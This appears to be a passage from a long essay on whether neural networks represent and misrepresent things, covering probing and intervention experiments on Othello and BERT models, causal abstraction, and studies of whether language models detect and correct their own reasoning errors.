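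The board edits also show that Misrepresentation is possible in principle. When researchers edited an activation so that it represented a white disc as black, the network predicted moves that were legal on the false board but not on the real one. But the researchers introduced this error themselves. To show that one of the network's own mistakes was a misrepresentation, they would have to start from an illegal prediction made without any edit, check whether a probe reads some square wrongly, correct that square in the activation, and see whether the illegal move disappears. The main network rarely predicts illegal moves, but the championship network's top move was illegal about one time in twenty.

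### Matching a network to a simpler model

In the Othello experiments, researchers knew from the rules how the altered board should change the legal moves. Causal abstraction generalises this idea. Researchers write down a simple model of how a task might be done, match parts of the network to the model's variables, and test whether changing a part of the network has the same effect as changing the matching variable.

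Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a task from psychology as their example. A participant sees two pairs of pictures and answers "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. A simple model of the task has a variable B₁, which is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 if it doesn't, and B₂, which is defined the same way for the second pair. The model outputs "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

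Suppose the first input is two diamonds and two smiling faces. Both variables are 1, and the answer is "yes". Researchers run the network on a second input in which the faces differ, and copy the part of its activations that they have matched to B₂ into the first run. Setting B₂ to 0 in the simple model changes its answer to "no", so the network's answer should change to "no" as well. They repeat this for other inputs and for B₁. Formally, for every intervention i on the network,

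τ(Run(network after i)) = Run(model after ω(i))

where ω finds the matching intervention on the simple model and τ translates the network's state into the model's variables. The adding network fails this test for the model it seems to follow, because replacing the value of i + j has no effect on its answer.

Trained networks seldom assign one variable to one set of units. Geiger and colleagues report that earlier work found no such assignment in a network trained for the matching task. The variables lined up with the activations only after a rotation, which replaces each activation with a weighted sum of the original activations.

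A match is also rarely perfect. Suppose there are ten facial expressions, which makes 100 ordered pairs, and the network's state for the second pair is right for 99 of them. In the remaining case, a smirk followed by a smile, the network enters the state it normally enters for matching faces and gives the wrong answer. It is natural to say that the state misrepresents the two faces as matching.

But another simple model fits the network exactly. In this model, the second variable is 1 if the faces match *or if a smirk comes before a smile*. Under this model, the network made no mistake about what its state represents. The disjunction problem therefore remains, because interventions only show what a state does. Both models match that behavior in 99 cases, and the more complicated one also matches it in the last.

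Geiger and colleagues suggest two reasons for preferring the simpler model anyway. The first is that it may better predict the network's behaviour on new inputs, such as pairs of arrows instead of faces. The second is that the larger system may treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it, so that the simpler model describes the behaviour that these corrections lead to. The first reason is good scientific practice, but it makes the error depend on which explanation is most useful to researchers. Under the second, the system would help determine what counts as an error, but researchers would have to show that the correction happens.

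Geiger and colleagues discuss a 2025 theorem by Sutter and colleagues about networks that solve a task and meet a few other conditions. If the mapping between network and model can be arbitrarily complicated, such a network implements every algorithm for the task that could fit inside it. The mappings the theorem guarantees are so contrived that Sutter and colleagues had great difficulty finding them in practice, but a successful match still means little unless the researchers restricted the mapping beforehand. The linear edits to the Othello network are convincing partly because adding one direction is such a simple operation.

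### How an edit can mislead

An edit may put the network into a state that it never enters on its own. In the small example, perhaps no real sentence produces the activation (−1, 1). The decoder's response to it might then be poor evidence of how the network handles real plurals. Harding warns that the problem gets worse when many layers follow the edit, because each layer can amplify the strange behaviour. Copying an activation from another input reduces the risk, since the network did compute those values. But if researchers copy only part of the activation, its combination with the values left in place may still be new. They can also keep the edit as small as possible and compare its effect with that of a random edit of the same size.

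Copying has a drawback for studying errors. To correct a state about "waltzes" by copying from another sentence, researchers have to assume that BERT represents that sentence's noun correctly, which is part of what they wanted to find out.

An edit may also change other properties. A common way to ablate a property is to remove the activation's component along the probe's direction. In the example, that turns (2, 1) into (0.8, 1.6). The probe for number is now at 50 percent, as intended, but the tense probe's score has risen from 1 to 1.6. If the verb changes, either property could be responsible. Researchers can test for such side effects only in properties they think of. Harding recommends probing for many, since an extra probe takes little effort, and accepts that some pairs may be impossible to separate. In that case there may be no fact about which of the two properties the activation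 represents.

Finally, the edited state may affect the output by a route that the network doesn't normally rely on. In the Othello network, Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which the probes first read the whole board correctly with the layer at which the network first had the right set of moves. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes had the right moves at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. When few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, a shortcut that doesn't need the whole board may be enough. Yet editing the internal board state in 1,000 late positions still controlled the predictions, with an average of only 0.11 errors. The edits therefore show that the board state can determine the network's late-game predictions, but not that it did so before the intervention.

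The opposite mistake is to conclude that a state has no role because editing it changes nothing. Yetman compares this to a house that burns down because of a simultaneous grease fire and lightning strike. Preventing either one alone would not have saved the house. A network may likewise have two states that are each enough to produce an answer. Researchers can rerun a network on the same input, so they can disable each state separately and then both together. An edit can also fail because a layer undoes it, as happened when one restored the flipped disc. Someone who edited one layer and looked only at the final moves might have missed the board state.

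### Whether misrepresentation and the task belong in the definition

Yetman accepts conditions close to Harding's Information and Use, and cites Nanda and colleagues' edits to argue that the Othello network has genuine representations. But Yetman rejects two other parts of Harding's account.

Harding's Misrepresentation criterion requires that a representation can be wrong. Harding includes it because researchers want to explain why models fail, and because a wrong representation is different from no representation. If BERT had no information about word class, it could not have taken "waltzes" for a verb. Yetman replies that errors in a representation don't explain failure on their own, because success and failure also depend on how a system uses the representation. A driver with an accurate map of Toronto will get lost if they hold it upside down, while a driver whose map shows only the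 highways correctly will do fine if they stay on the highways. Yetman therefore sees no need to make the possibility of error part of the definition.

These examples show that accuracy and success don't always go together, but they don't count against Harding's criterion, which requires only that errors be possible. The examples themselves assume that a map can be wrong. They are a bigger problem for Harding's test, which says that an activation misrepresents a property if and only if correcting it improves the output. Correcting the side streets on the second driver's map would not improve a trip along the highway, so by this test the map doesn't misrepresent them. In a network, two errors might cancel out, and correcting only one would make the output worse. Harding acknowledges that misrepresentation usually, but not always, harms performance. It would be safer to treat an improvement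 as evidence of misrepresentation than as its definition.

On Harding's account, activations represent a property relative to a particular task. Yetman also objects to this condition, arguing that it makes the claim too narrow to be useful. Having a map of Toronto explains how someone gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, but it also explains how they get between any other two points in the city. Harding has a practical reason for specifying the task. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model's states have content that doesn't depend on human interpretation, and a stated task lets researchers distinguish good output from bad before that disagreement is resolved.

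Yetman is right that "represents number" should mean more than "uses number when choosing between 'is' and 'are'". But an experiment can only test particular tasks. If ablating the same state also disrupted the choice between "himself" and "themselves", and the model's answer to "how many people are meant?", the broader claim would be reasonable. Until someone runs those tests, Harding's narrower claim describes the evidence better.

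### Who makes the correction

If a correct intervention at "waltzes" changes BERT's label to "grammatical", the researchers have good evidence that BERT's state was wrong and that it caused the mistake. But they chose the property, supplied its true label, found the direction in which to shift the state, and shifted it. The intervention doesn't change BERT's weights, so BERT will make the same mistake the next time it processes the sentence without their help. The experiment shows that BERT would have done better in a different state, but it doesn't show that BERT could have reached that state on its own.

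In the Othello experiments, the procedure that replaces the true board with a false one would also replace a false board with the true one if the researcher entered a different label. The network's predictions closely followed the false boards, including boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce. If the network had registered that those boards conflicted with the moves it had received, and this had affected its predictions, they should not have fitted the false boards so well.

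The layer that restored the flipped disc may have compared the edited square with the earlier moves and responded to the conflict, which would come close to meeting Bickhard's requirement. But it would also have restored the disc if it had recalculated the square from the earlier activations, whatever the edited state was. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to find a signal that appears only when the state and the moves disagree, and show that it changes what the network does next.

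## Tests of whether models notice and correct their own mistakes

A language model that writes out its reasoning can correct itself without anyone editing its activations. For example, it might write "7 × 8 = 54" while solving a word problem, then two lines later write "no, 7 × 8 is 56" and rework the rest. It has to detect that something is wrong, locate the faulty step and repair it, all without a person or tool telling it that the answer was wrong.

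A model can be able to recognise its mistakes without being able to correct them, or the reverse. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) collected the wrong solutions that three older models gave to 500 school maths problems. One prompt asked the model whether its solution was correct, and another asked it to check the solution and fix any errors. GPT-3.5 recognised 82 percent of its errors but fixed only 27 percent. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10 percent (15 errors) and fixed 29 percent (43 errors), so it must have fixed at least 28 that it had failed to recognise. It may have solved those problems again and reached a different answer.

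Locating an error is a separate difficulty from correcting it. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) reports that models could correct mistakes in their reasoning once researchers told them where the mistakes were. Li instead gave three models the locations they had proposed themselves, and two of them fixed fewer errors than they had when given no location.

### What can pass for self-correction

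Solving a problem again can look like self-correction because a model's answers vary between attempts. Suppose a model has a 70 percent chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt, and gets 70 right and 30 wrong. If it attempts them all again without checking its earlier answers, about 21 of the wrong answers become right and about 21 of the right answers become wrong, so accuracy stays at 70 percent. Researchers can exclude this explanation by counting changes in both directions and comparing the self-correction method with the same number of independent attempts.

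Using an answer key to choose which problems a model retries hides its tendency to change correct answers to wrong ones. If the model retries only the problems it got wrong, it keeps the 21 repairs and loses nothing, so accuracy rises to 91 percent even though the model noticed none of its mistakes. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that some early successes depended on such a key. GPT-3.5 improved from 75.8 to 89.7 percent on multiple-choice commonsense questions with the key, but fell to 38.1 percent when it had to review every answer and decide for itself which to keep. Also without the key, GPT-4 fell from 95.5 to 91.5 percent on school maths after one round of review, and to 89.0 percent after two.

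Huang and colleagues also tested a method in which copies of a model criticise one another's answers. With nine responses per problem, the method scored 83.0 percent on school maths, while a majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2 percent. The extra attempts alone could therefore explain the method's improvement over a single answer.

The wording of a prompt can also suggest that an answer is wrong, as "Find the mistake in your answer" does, so a fair test uses the same neutral request after right and wrong answers. A review prompt may also contain instructions that the first prompt left out. On a constrained writing task, a published self-correction method had raised the score from 44 to 67. Huang and colleagues put the missing instructions in the first prompt, and the model scored 81.8 on its first attempt. The correction step then lowered the score to 75.1.

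Tools raise a similar problem. If a model runs its program and receives an error message, the tool has detected the fault, and the model only has to respond. Researchers who want to test whether the model can detect faults by itself therefore withhold such results.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

We can learn little from the share of errors a model catches unless we also know how often it rejects correct answers. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, measures the ability to distinguish two kinds of case separately from the tendency to say "yes".

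As an invented example, take a model that answers 200 questions and gets 150 right. Asked whether each answer is correct, it accepts 135 of the right ones (90 percent) and 30 of the wrong ones (60 percent). *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) calls the first proportion the hit rate, H, and the second the false-alarm rate, FA. The model's sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

where z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Here z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.6) is 0.25, so d′ is 1.03. A model that accepted right and wrong answers equally often would score 0. If the model's evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong, a d′ of 1.03 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.77.

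The model can therefore tell its right answers from its wrong ones to some extent, but its verdicts are only slightly more accurate than accepting every answer would be. It accepts 135 right answers and rejects 20 wrong ones, so 77.5 percent of its verdicts are correct, compared with 75 percent if it accepted everything. Of the 35 answers it rejects, 15 are right.

The other quantity, the criterion, is how much evidence the model needs before it accepts an answer. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the formula c = −½(z(H) + z(FA)), which comes to −0.77 here. The negative sign means that the model accepts answers readily. If it became stricter with no change in sensitivity, it might accept 70 percent of its right answers and 31 percent of its wrong ones, and so catch 69 percent of its errors instead of 40 percent. Li tested recognition only on wrong solutions, where a model that rejected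 everything would have scored 100 percent, so the gap between 10 and 82 percent could come entirely from a difference in strictness.

A well-calibrated model can still be unable to identify its errors. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, imagines a model that always reports 90 percent confidence and is right 90 percent of the time. Its confidence is accurate on average but doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. In four small models, Cacioli instead measured the average log-probability each model assigned to the tokens of its own answer. On trivia questions, this signal separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.85. But a researcher reads the signal here, much as with a probe, while a self-monitoring test also requires the model to act on it.

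### Results since 2023

Models can now correct some kinds of answer without feedback. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to answer, review their answers and revise them. One task was to set variables to true or false so that every part of a logical formula holds. Finding such a solution can be hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values. Review removed an average of 66 percent of the errors on this task. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6 to 93.6 percent, and it turned no right answers into wrong ones.

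Stav and colleagues did not compare review with a second independent attempt. But simply retrying should change about as many answers from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so it can't easily explain Haiku's result. It could explain more of the result on expert-level exam questions, which are much harder to check. On those questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6 percent of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3 percent from right to wrong. In the word-association game Codenames, Haiku changed its clue on about 99 percent of turns, so it wasn't singling out its mistakes, and its score fell.

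Developers now train many models to reason at length before answering, and these models often check their work without being asked. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined what eight of them wrote after first reaching an answer to a maths problem. More than 90 percent of these reflections only confirmed the previous answer, and usually under 2 percent corrected a wrong one. Together, the reflections improved accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Most of them may have followed answers that were already correct, so the 2 percent figure does not measure how often models detect their mistakes. The method also misses corrections a model makes before first stating an answer.

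*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes reactive correction, which follows an open contradiction or a failed check, from proactive correction, in which the model goes back over its reasoning although no error has surfaced. It looked for both throughout the reasoning and found that proactive correction was largely absent in ordinary models but appeared consistently in reasoning models. This is good evidence that reasoning models sometimes act on internal uncertainty. But the study counted only cases that ended in a correct answer, so it can't show how often the same models treat a correct step as doubtful.

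Models sometimes correct an error without writing the correction down. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted errors into the reasoning of several R1 models and read their activations. In 55 to 78 percent of cases, the final answer was right even though the reasoning still contained the error. Open-ended work seems harder to correct. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), models repeated the same kind of failure in 85 percent of attempts at reflection, and reasoning models improved no more than the others.

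A model may also fail to correct an error it can recognise. Chat models receive text divided into turns labelled as the user's or the model's. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested whether models corrected the same error when it appeared in each kind of turn. The "blind spot" is the proportion by which a model's correction rate falls when the error is in its own turn. For example, a model that corrects 80 percent of errors in the user's turn and 28 percent in its own has a blind spot of 1 − 28/80, or 65 percent. The average across 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5 percent. Reasoning models showed only a small gap, and sometimes they did better on errors in their own turn.

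Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89 percent. But Tsui added the word only after errors, so it acted as a hint. Tsui had also inserted these errors rather than taking them from the models' own output. When Tsui took mistakes that models had actually made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent.

### Confidence at the moment of the error

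*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) tested separately whether models notice their own errors and whether they repair them. Four models with 7 to 15 billion weights made 15,200 attempts at maths problems. After every step, the model had to state its confidence, as a percentage, in that step and in everything so far being correct, a measure known as verbal confidence. The request was the same after right and wrong steps, so it gave no hint about where the errors were.

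Theron then kept the problems that a model solved on some attempts but not others, which shows that the model could solve them. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, used a reference solution to find the first wrong step in each failed attempt, without seeing the confidence ratings. In a blind check of 30 cases, Theron agreed with its choice of step in 28. This produced 2,017 attempts with a located error.

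The models' confidence hardly changed at these errors. The average rating at the first wrong step ranged from 95.1 to 99.9 percent across the models and both types of rating. Confidence in the solution so far fell by ten points or more at 8.7 percent of Llama's errors, compared with 4.1 percent of matching steps in its correct solutions. In the other three models, such drops occurred at no more than 1.6 percent of errors.

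Theron also measured how well the ratings separated sound steps from steps at or after the first error. Later steps are more likely to follow an error, so the step number alone gave AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.74. To remove this advantage, Theron compared only steps at the same position in a solution. The AUROC for confidence was then between 0.500 and 0.561, close to chance.

In the second part of the study, Theron cut each solution off just after the wrong step, set both ratings there to either 95 or 10 percent, and let the model continue. In another condition, Theron kept the model's own ratings and added a statement that the step contained an error. The table gives the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer, including some that started from a correct step.

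| Model | Wrong step, own rating | Wrong step, 95% | Wrong step, 10% | Wrong step, told of error | Correct step, 95% | Correct step, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4 | 21.2 | 27.5 | 37.0 | 92.6 | 89.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.4 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 35.2 | 81.8 | 68.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.6 | 4.7 | 8.4 | 13.3 | 69.7 | 62.1 |
| Phi-4 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 24.5 | 43.0 | 93.8 | 75.7 |

The first column shows how often each model recovered when it continued several times from the same point. Qwen recovered in 21.4 percent of these continuations, which could account for most of its 27.5 percent recovery after inserted doubt. Comparing recovery after a 10 percent rating with recovery after a 95 percent rating isolates the effect of doubt, because the format is identical. Doubt added 6.3 percentage points for Qwen and 22.5 for Phi-4. When the prompt also included an instruction to re-examine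 the work if the rating fell below 50 percent, recovery after a 10 percent rating rose to 38.0 percent for Qwen, 32.5 for Llama, 9.4 for Mistral and 38.5 for Phi-4.

Inserting doubt also hurt performance when the step was correct. Llama gained 10.2 points after wrong steps and lost 13.0 after correct ones. If an outside monitor decided when to insert the doubt, at least 56 percent of its warnings (13.0/(10.2 + 13.0)) would have to be right for Llama to break even. With the instruction to re-examine, Llama's loss on correct steps grew to 22.8 points.

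Theron concludes that the main obstacle is noticing errors, not repairing them. The flat ratings are strong evidence that these models did not report their errors as they made them. Repair was also limited. Even when told explicitly that the step was wrong, the models reached the right answer in at most 43 percent of cases. The experiment does not distinguish between models failing to register the errors and registering them without lowering their ratings. Theron did not ask the models to judge the same steps in a separate prompt, and did not test larger models or reasoning models, which might behave differently.

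### Agents that hear their own corrupted messages

In Theron's experiment, the signal of doubt came from the researcher. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, trained small networks that learned to produce such a signal themselves. Two agents play a cooperative game over ten steps. Each sees its own private state (0, 1 or 2) only at the start. To earn the shared reward, each must choose actions that depend on both states, so they have to communicate their states to each other. They can send one of six tokens, for a small penalty, or stay silent. The tokens have no preset meanings.

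After an agent sends a message, it receives an echo of that message at the next step. During training, a random token replaced the original message in a quarter of cases. To test the trained agents, Wu and Xiao forced a mismatch between the message an agent had chosen and its echo. The mismatch raised the agent's probability of speaking at the next step by an average of 23 percentage points.

To check whether the agents had merely learned to respond to an extra input, Wu and Xiao trained other agents with an echo from a different game, which had the same statistics but no connection to the current message. These agents learned to communicate equally well, but a mismatch had practically no effect on them. In another version, each agent received its own token and its partner's in random order, without labels. The agents learned to tell which message was theirs, because a change to an agent's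 own token raised its probability of speaking by 24 points, compared with 7 for a change to its partner's.

The new message also helped the partner identify the sender's state. When Wu and Xiao replaced the sender's response to a mismatch with a token from another game, the partner made more mistakes about that state. The actual response raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points when the mismatch came at the third step, and it helped in all ten training runs. Agents responded less to later mismatches, when their partners usually knew the state already and a repair would help little. In a version where an agent's state could change during the game, agents that responded to a mismatch sent the token for their new state, so the response was not a fixed reflex to repeat the earlier message.

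The size of the effect varied widely across runs. With ordinary random corruption instead of a forced mismatch, the agents often spoke up again in only three of the ten runs and hardly responded in two.

### How close these tests come to Bickhard's requirement

The echo experiment is the nearest match to Bickhard's frog. An agent acts, the result differs from the one its action should have produced, and the difference changes what the agent does next. Wu and Xiao contrast this with a thermostat, which also corrects itself but compares the temperature with a setting a person chose. The agents compare the echo with a message they chose, in a code they developed.

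However, the agents detect only that a message went wrong. Suppose an agent's state is 1 but its memory holds 2. It sends the token for 2 and the echo returns the same token, so the agent detects no mismatch even though it has misrepresented its own state. An agent that detects errors in its messages may therefore be unable to detect errors in the states behind them. The designers also supplied the reward that makes a failed message matter, so a follower of Bickhard could deny that such a message is a failure for the agent itself.

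The tests on language models are further from the requirement, because a model can reread its text without finding that an internal state was false. Once a model has written "7 × 8 = 54", the line is part of its input, just as if a user had written it. The model can reject the line by working out the product again, without any access to the state that produced the mistake. In a model that writes from left to right, later tokens don't change the activations at earlier ones. The correction could still meet the requirement, since Bickhard's frog doesn't revise its past states either. But the frog's failed tongue flick counts against the particular indication that led to it. Researchers would still have to show that the model's correction depends on the state that produced the line, not just on the words.

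A wrong answer is also not a failed interaction. If a model answers 54 instead of 56 and the conversation ends, everything that happens to the model is the same as if it had answered correctly, and only the person with the answer key knows about the error. The logic task in Stav and colleagues' study comes closer to a failed interaction. A model that substitutes its values into the formula can predict that every part will be true and then compute that one is false, so it has tested its answer with a step that could contradict it.

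Researchers who study self-correction exclude tool results as outside feedback, but Bickhard has no reason to exclude them all. An answer key gives the model someone else's judgment, but when a model runs its own program and the program crashes, the result comes from the model's own action, much as the frog's missing meal comes from the frog's. A test of Bickhard's requirement would withhold the answer key but let the model act and see what happens. It would then check whether the model treats the crash as evidence against whatever led it to write the program that way, or just tries another program.

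A system can meet the requirement while missing nearly all of its errors, so Theron's negative result does not show that the models fail it. Llama's confidence fell more often at errors than at correct steps, so it may have detected a few errors. But the requirement is far too weak for someone who wants to rely on a model to catch its own mistakes. That person needs to know how many mistakes the model misses and how many correct steps it abandons.

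## Studies that compare a probe with the model's own judgement of the same errors

The models in Theron's experiment kept their confidence ratings near the maximum when they made mistakes. Perhaps nothing in their activations marked the mistakes, or perhaps something did but the ratings didn't reflect it. To find out, researchers can train a probe on a model's activations and ask the model to judge the same answers. They can then change the activations and see whether the model's judgement or its answers change. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 each do part of this. All five found probes that work well, but they differ on whether the network itself uses the information the probes detect.

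### A probe for wrong maths solutions

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) asked models to solve competition maths problems step by step and then rate their confidence from 1 to 5. They also trained a linear probe to predict from the activation at the last token of each solution whether the final answer was wrong. For Qwen2.5-3B, a probe trained on 100 problems reached an AUROC of 0.95 on 200 others. The model's average confidence rating was 4.87 for right answers and 4.55 for wrong ones.

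The ratings separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.67, even though those two averages make them look almost worthless. Checking whether five attempts at a problem agreed, which needs no access to activations, gave 0.82. The probe did best on Qwen2.5-3B and scored between 0.72 and 0.85 on the four other models that Yuan and colleagues tested with separate problems. Probes trained on the maths problems scored only about 0.55 on commonsense questions, so they probably don't detect a general state that means "this answer is wrong".

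One of the wrong solutions is to a problem that asks how much milk a farmer gets in a week from 52 cows that each give 5 litres a day. The model correctly worked out 260 litres a day, then multiplied by 30 instead of 7. The probe gave a 93 percent chance of an error, while the model rated its confidence 5 out of 5. Yuan and colleagues write that no surface cue distinguishes this solution from a correct one, but a reader can find the mistake in the text by knowing that a week has 7 days.

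The paper's claim that the text conceals the error depends on a weak comparison. A classifier trained on how often each word appears in the first step of a solution scored 0.59, against 0.79 for a probe reading the activation at that step. But a classifier that counts words can't detect that 30 is the wrong number of days. A second language model checking the reasoning would be a fairer comparison, since the activation contains no information that the text lacks. The probe's 0.79 also comes from only 89 solutions, with a 95 percent interval from 0.63 to 0.84. On those same solutions the probe scored 0.80 at the end of the reasoning, and the paper doesn't explain why this is so far below 0.95.

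The difficulty of the problems could account for much of the 0.95. To check, Yuan and colleagues generated five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. In the four ordinary models they checked, only 13 to 24 problems had both. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's average score was 0.48 for wrong solutions and 0.28 for right ones, a gap of 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65. The same conversion gives between 0.54 and 0.69 across the four models. In a reasoning model, wrong solutions scored slightly lower than right ones, although with 14 problems this could easily be chance. The probe does seem to detect something besides difficulty in some models, but much less than one would infer from the 0.95.

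Part of the probe's score may also come from unfinished solutions. The study limits reasoning to 512 tokens. A solution that reached that limit before giving a final answer would count as wrong, and a probe at the last token could detect that the text had stopped partway. The largest model, with 72 billion weights, solved only 33 percent of the problems, compared with 53 percent for the 3-billion-weight model. That is hard to explain unless many of its "errors" were problems of length or format. This model also had the highest probe score in cross-validation, 0.98.

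### Four attempts to turn the signal into better answers

Yuan and colleagues next tried to use the signal to improve the models' accuracy. They first subtracted the probe's error direction from the activations while the model wrote. The 3B model's accuracy rose from 53 percent to at most 56 percent, and the strongest setting lowered it to 47 percent. The 7B model's accuracy rose from 60 percent to at most 64 percent.

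Then they generated 12 solutions per problem and kept the one that the probe scored as least likely to be wrong. With the 3B model, this gave 62 percent accuracy, compared with 56 percent for a random choice and 75 percent for a majority vote. For 88 percent of problems, at least one of the 12 solutions was right. This experiment changes nothing inside the network, so it can't show whether the network uses the signal. It confirms that the probe is poor at ranking solutions to the same problem, as the difficulty control suggested.

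Prompting the models to revise their solutions lowered accuracy by three points. When the researchers used the answer key to request revisions only of wrong solutions, accuracy rose from 60 to 61 percent for the 3B model and from 70 to 71 percent for the 7B model. Even with perfect error detection, then, the 3B model corrected roughly one in 40 of its wrong answers and the 7B model roughly one in 30.

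In the final experiment, Yuan and colleagues took activations from a correct solution and patched them into a new attempt at the same problem. An equal blend of old and new activations made the 3B model's output incoherent, which reduced its accuracy from 65 percent to zero. They conclude from the four failures that the error signal is "diagnostic, not causal".

When patching wrecks the output, it can't show that the network doesn't use its error signal, because a network that relied heavily on that signal would break down too. Harding's control condition requires an edit to leave other properties unchanged. Blending in activations from another solution fails this condition because it also carries over the step that solution had reached and the quantities in it.

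One version of the experiment subtracts only the error direction, which comes closer to meeting the condition. Under the gentler setting, the 3B model's accuracy stayed at 65 percent and the 7B model's rose from 33 to 47 percent. All the percentages reported for the 7B model in this experiment are consistent with a sample of 15. If that was the sample size, the increase is two more correct answers, which is too few to show whether the signal matters.

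Accuracy may also be the wrong thing to measure. If the network uses the signal to decide how confident to sound or whether to recheck a step, subtracting the signal would remove a warning, with no reason to expect better answers. Yuan and colleagues compare the signal to a thermometer, which can't cure a fever. But a thermometer in a thermostat has a causal role because it controls when the heating runs, even though changing its reading won't repair a broken boiler. A better test would strengthen the signal during a correct solution and check whether the model lowers its rating or rechecks its work. Until someone does this, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that these four methods failed to turn the signal into much better answers.

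### First-order and second-order confidence

A network could judge its answers in two ways, which neuroscientists who study decisions call first-order and second-order. In a first-order system, confidence comes from the same signal that chose the answer. Suppose a model is asked which planet has the most known moons, and it gives "Jupiter" a probability of 45 percent and "Saturn" 40 percent. It answers "Jupiter", and its first-order confidence is 45 percent. Jupiter will still rank above Saturn no matter how many times the model consults this signal.

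In a second-order system, a partly separate process evaluates the finished answer. Given "most known moons: Jupiter", it might detect that the answer doesn't fit the question, even though the first process ranked that answer highest. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, a Google DeepMind study, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) compare this to recognising that a name is wrong after failing to recall the right one. They argue that a first-order system cannot conclude that it made an error. That is a little too strong, because a system that assigns its answer a 45 percent probability of being correct could conclude that the answer is probably wrong, although it could not come to rank a different answer higher.

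The experiment tested the distinction on Gemma 3 27B with 7,227 trivia questions. The model first gave a short answer without reasoning and chose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In a new prompt, it was given the question and its own answer and marked the answer as correct or incorrect with a single "Y" or "N". Finally, it was given its verdict and answered the question again.

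Gemma accepted 98 percent of its right answers and 68 percent of its wrong ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 1.67. It rejected 540 of its 1,764 wrong answers and roughly 2 percent of about 5,460 right ones, so it missed most of its errors, but around five in six of its rejections were correct.

Among wrong answers, Gemma's stated confidence predicted its verdict with an AUROC of 0.74, while the average log-probability of the answer's tokens predicted it no better than chance. This is good evidence against the simplest first-order account, in which Gemma's confidence just repeats the probabilities that produced the answer. It is not conclusive, because the average log-probability also depends on how many ways there are to phrase an answer, and a better measure of the model's original preference might predict the verdict better.

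Revision raised accuracy from 75.5 to 79.2 percent. Gemma always chose its most probable token, so random variation between attempts can't explain the gain. But the instructions for the first answer prohibited reasoning, while the second answers often contained some, so some of the improvement may come from the reasoning. A control in which Gemma answered in the second format without seeing its first answer would show how much.

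Gemma also repaired some wrong answers without first giving a verdict of "N". It changed 528 of the 540 wrong answers it had rejected and 27 percent of the wrong answers it had accepted, and about a third of the changes in each group produced the right answer. By these figures, the model had accepted roughly 100 of the approximately 275 answers it repaired. Li's results for Claude 3 Haiku, which fixed more errors than it recognised, show the same pattern.

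### A verdict that exists before the question

Gemma's activations contain something very like a verdict on its answer before the model processes the instruction to check it. In the verification prompt, a line break separates the answer from that instruction. The activation at the line break can draw on the question and the answer but not on the instruction, because attention in these models covers only the current and earlier tokens. Kumaran and colleagues trained a linear probe on this activation, about halfway up the network, to predict whether the model would go on to say "Y" or "N". The probe's AUROC was 0.986, compared with 0.908 for a classifier given the answer's log-probability, the model's stated confidence and whether the answer was correct. On wrong answers alone, the probe scored 0.958 and the classifier 0.715.

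To test whether the network uses this verdict, the researchers replaced the input for the answer's tokens with averages from other questions. On the 1,000 questions tested, d′ fell from 1.17 to 0.09, so the model could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. They then restored the original activation at one token and one layer. Restoring it at the line break raised d′ to 0.89, which recovers 74 percent of the loss. Restoring it at the next token, or at one further on, had no effect, although probes could read the verdict at both. As in the adding network, a probe can succeed at a place that does not affect the output.

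Erasing the activation at the line break alone had almost no effect, but erasing the activation at the last token of the answer did severe damage in the early and middle layers and reduced d′ to 0.82 at layer 27. Erasing both activations at layer 27 reduced d′ to 0.31. The judgement appears to be stored in two places, as in Yetman's house fire example, where removing one of the two causes would have changed nothing.

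Restoring the line-break activation might have given the later layers information about what the answer was, rather than whether it was right. An earlier paper, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), makes this less likely. The researchers took the line-break activation from a question on which Gemma had low confidence and inserted it after a different question and answer on which it had high confidence. Gemma's stated confidence fell, although the text had not changed. Swaps between two high-confidence questions had much less effect. The experiment measured confidence, not the yes-or-no verdict, but it shows that the activation carries an evaluation that can be moved from one answer to another.

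These results come closer to Bickhard's requirement than anything in Yuan and colleagues' study. The network has an internal state that evaluates its answer, that state affects its verdict on the answer, and the network nearly always changes an answer it has rejected. The correction was not spontaneous, since the prompt asked the model to check its answer, but the request was the same after right and wrong answers.

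### Predicting the verdict is not predicting the truth

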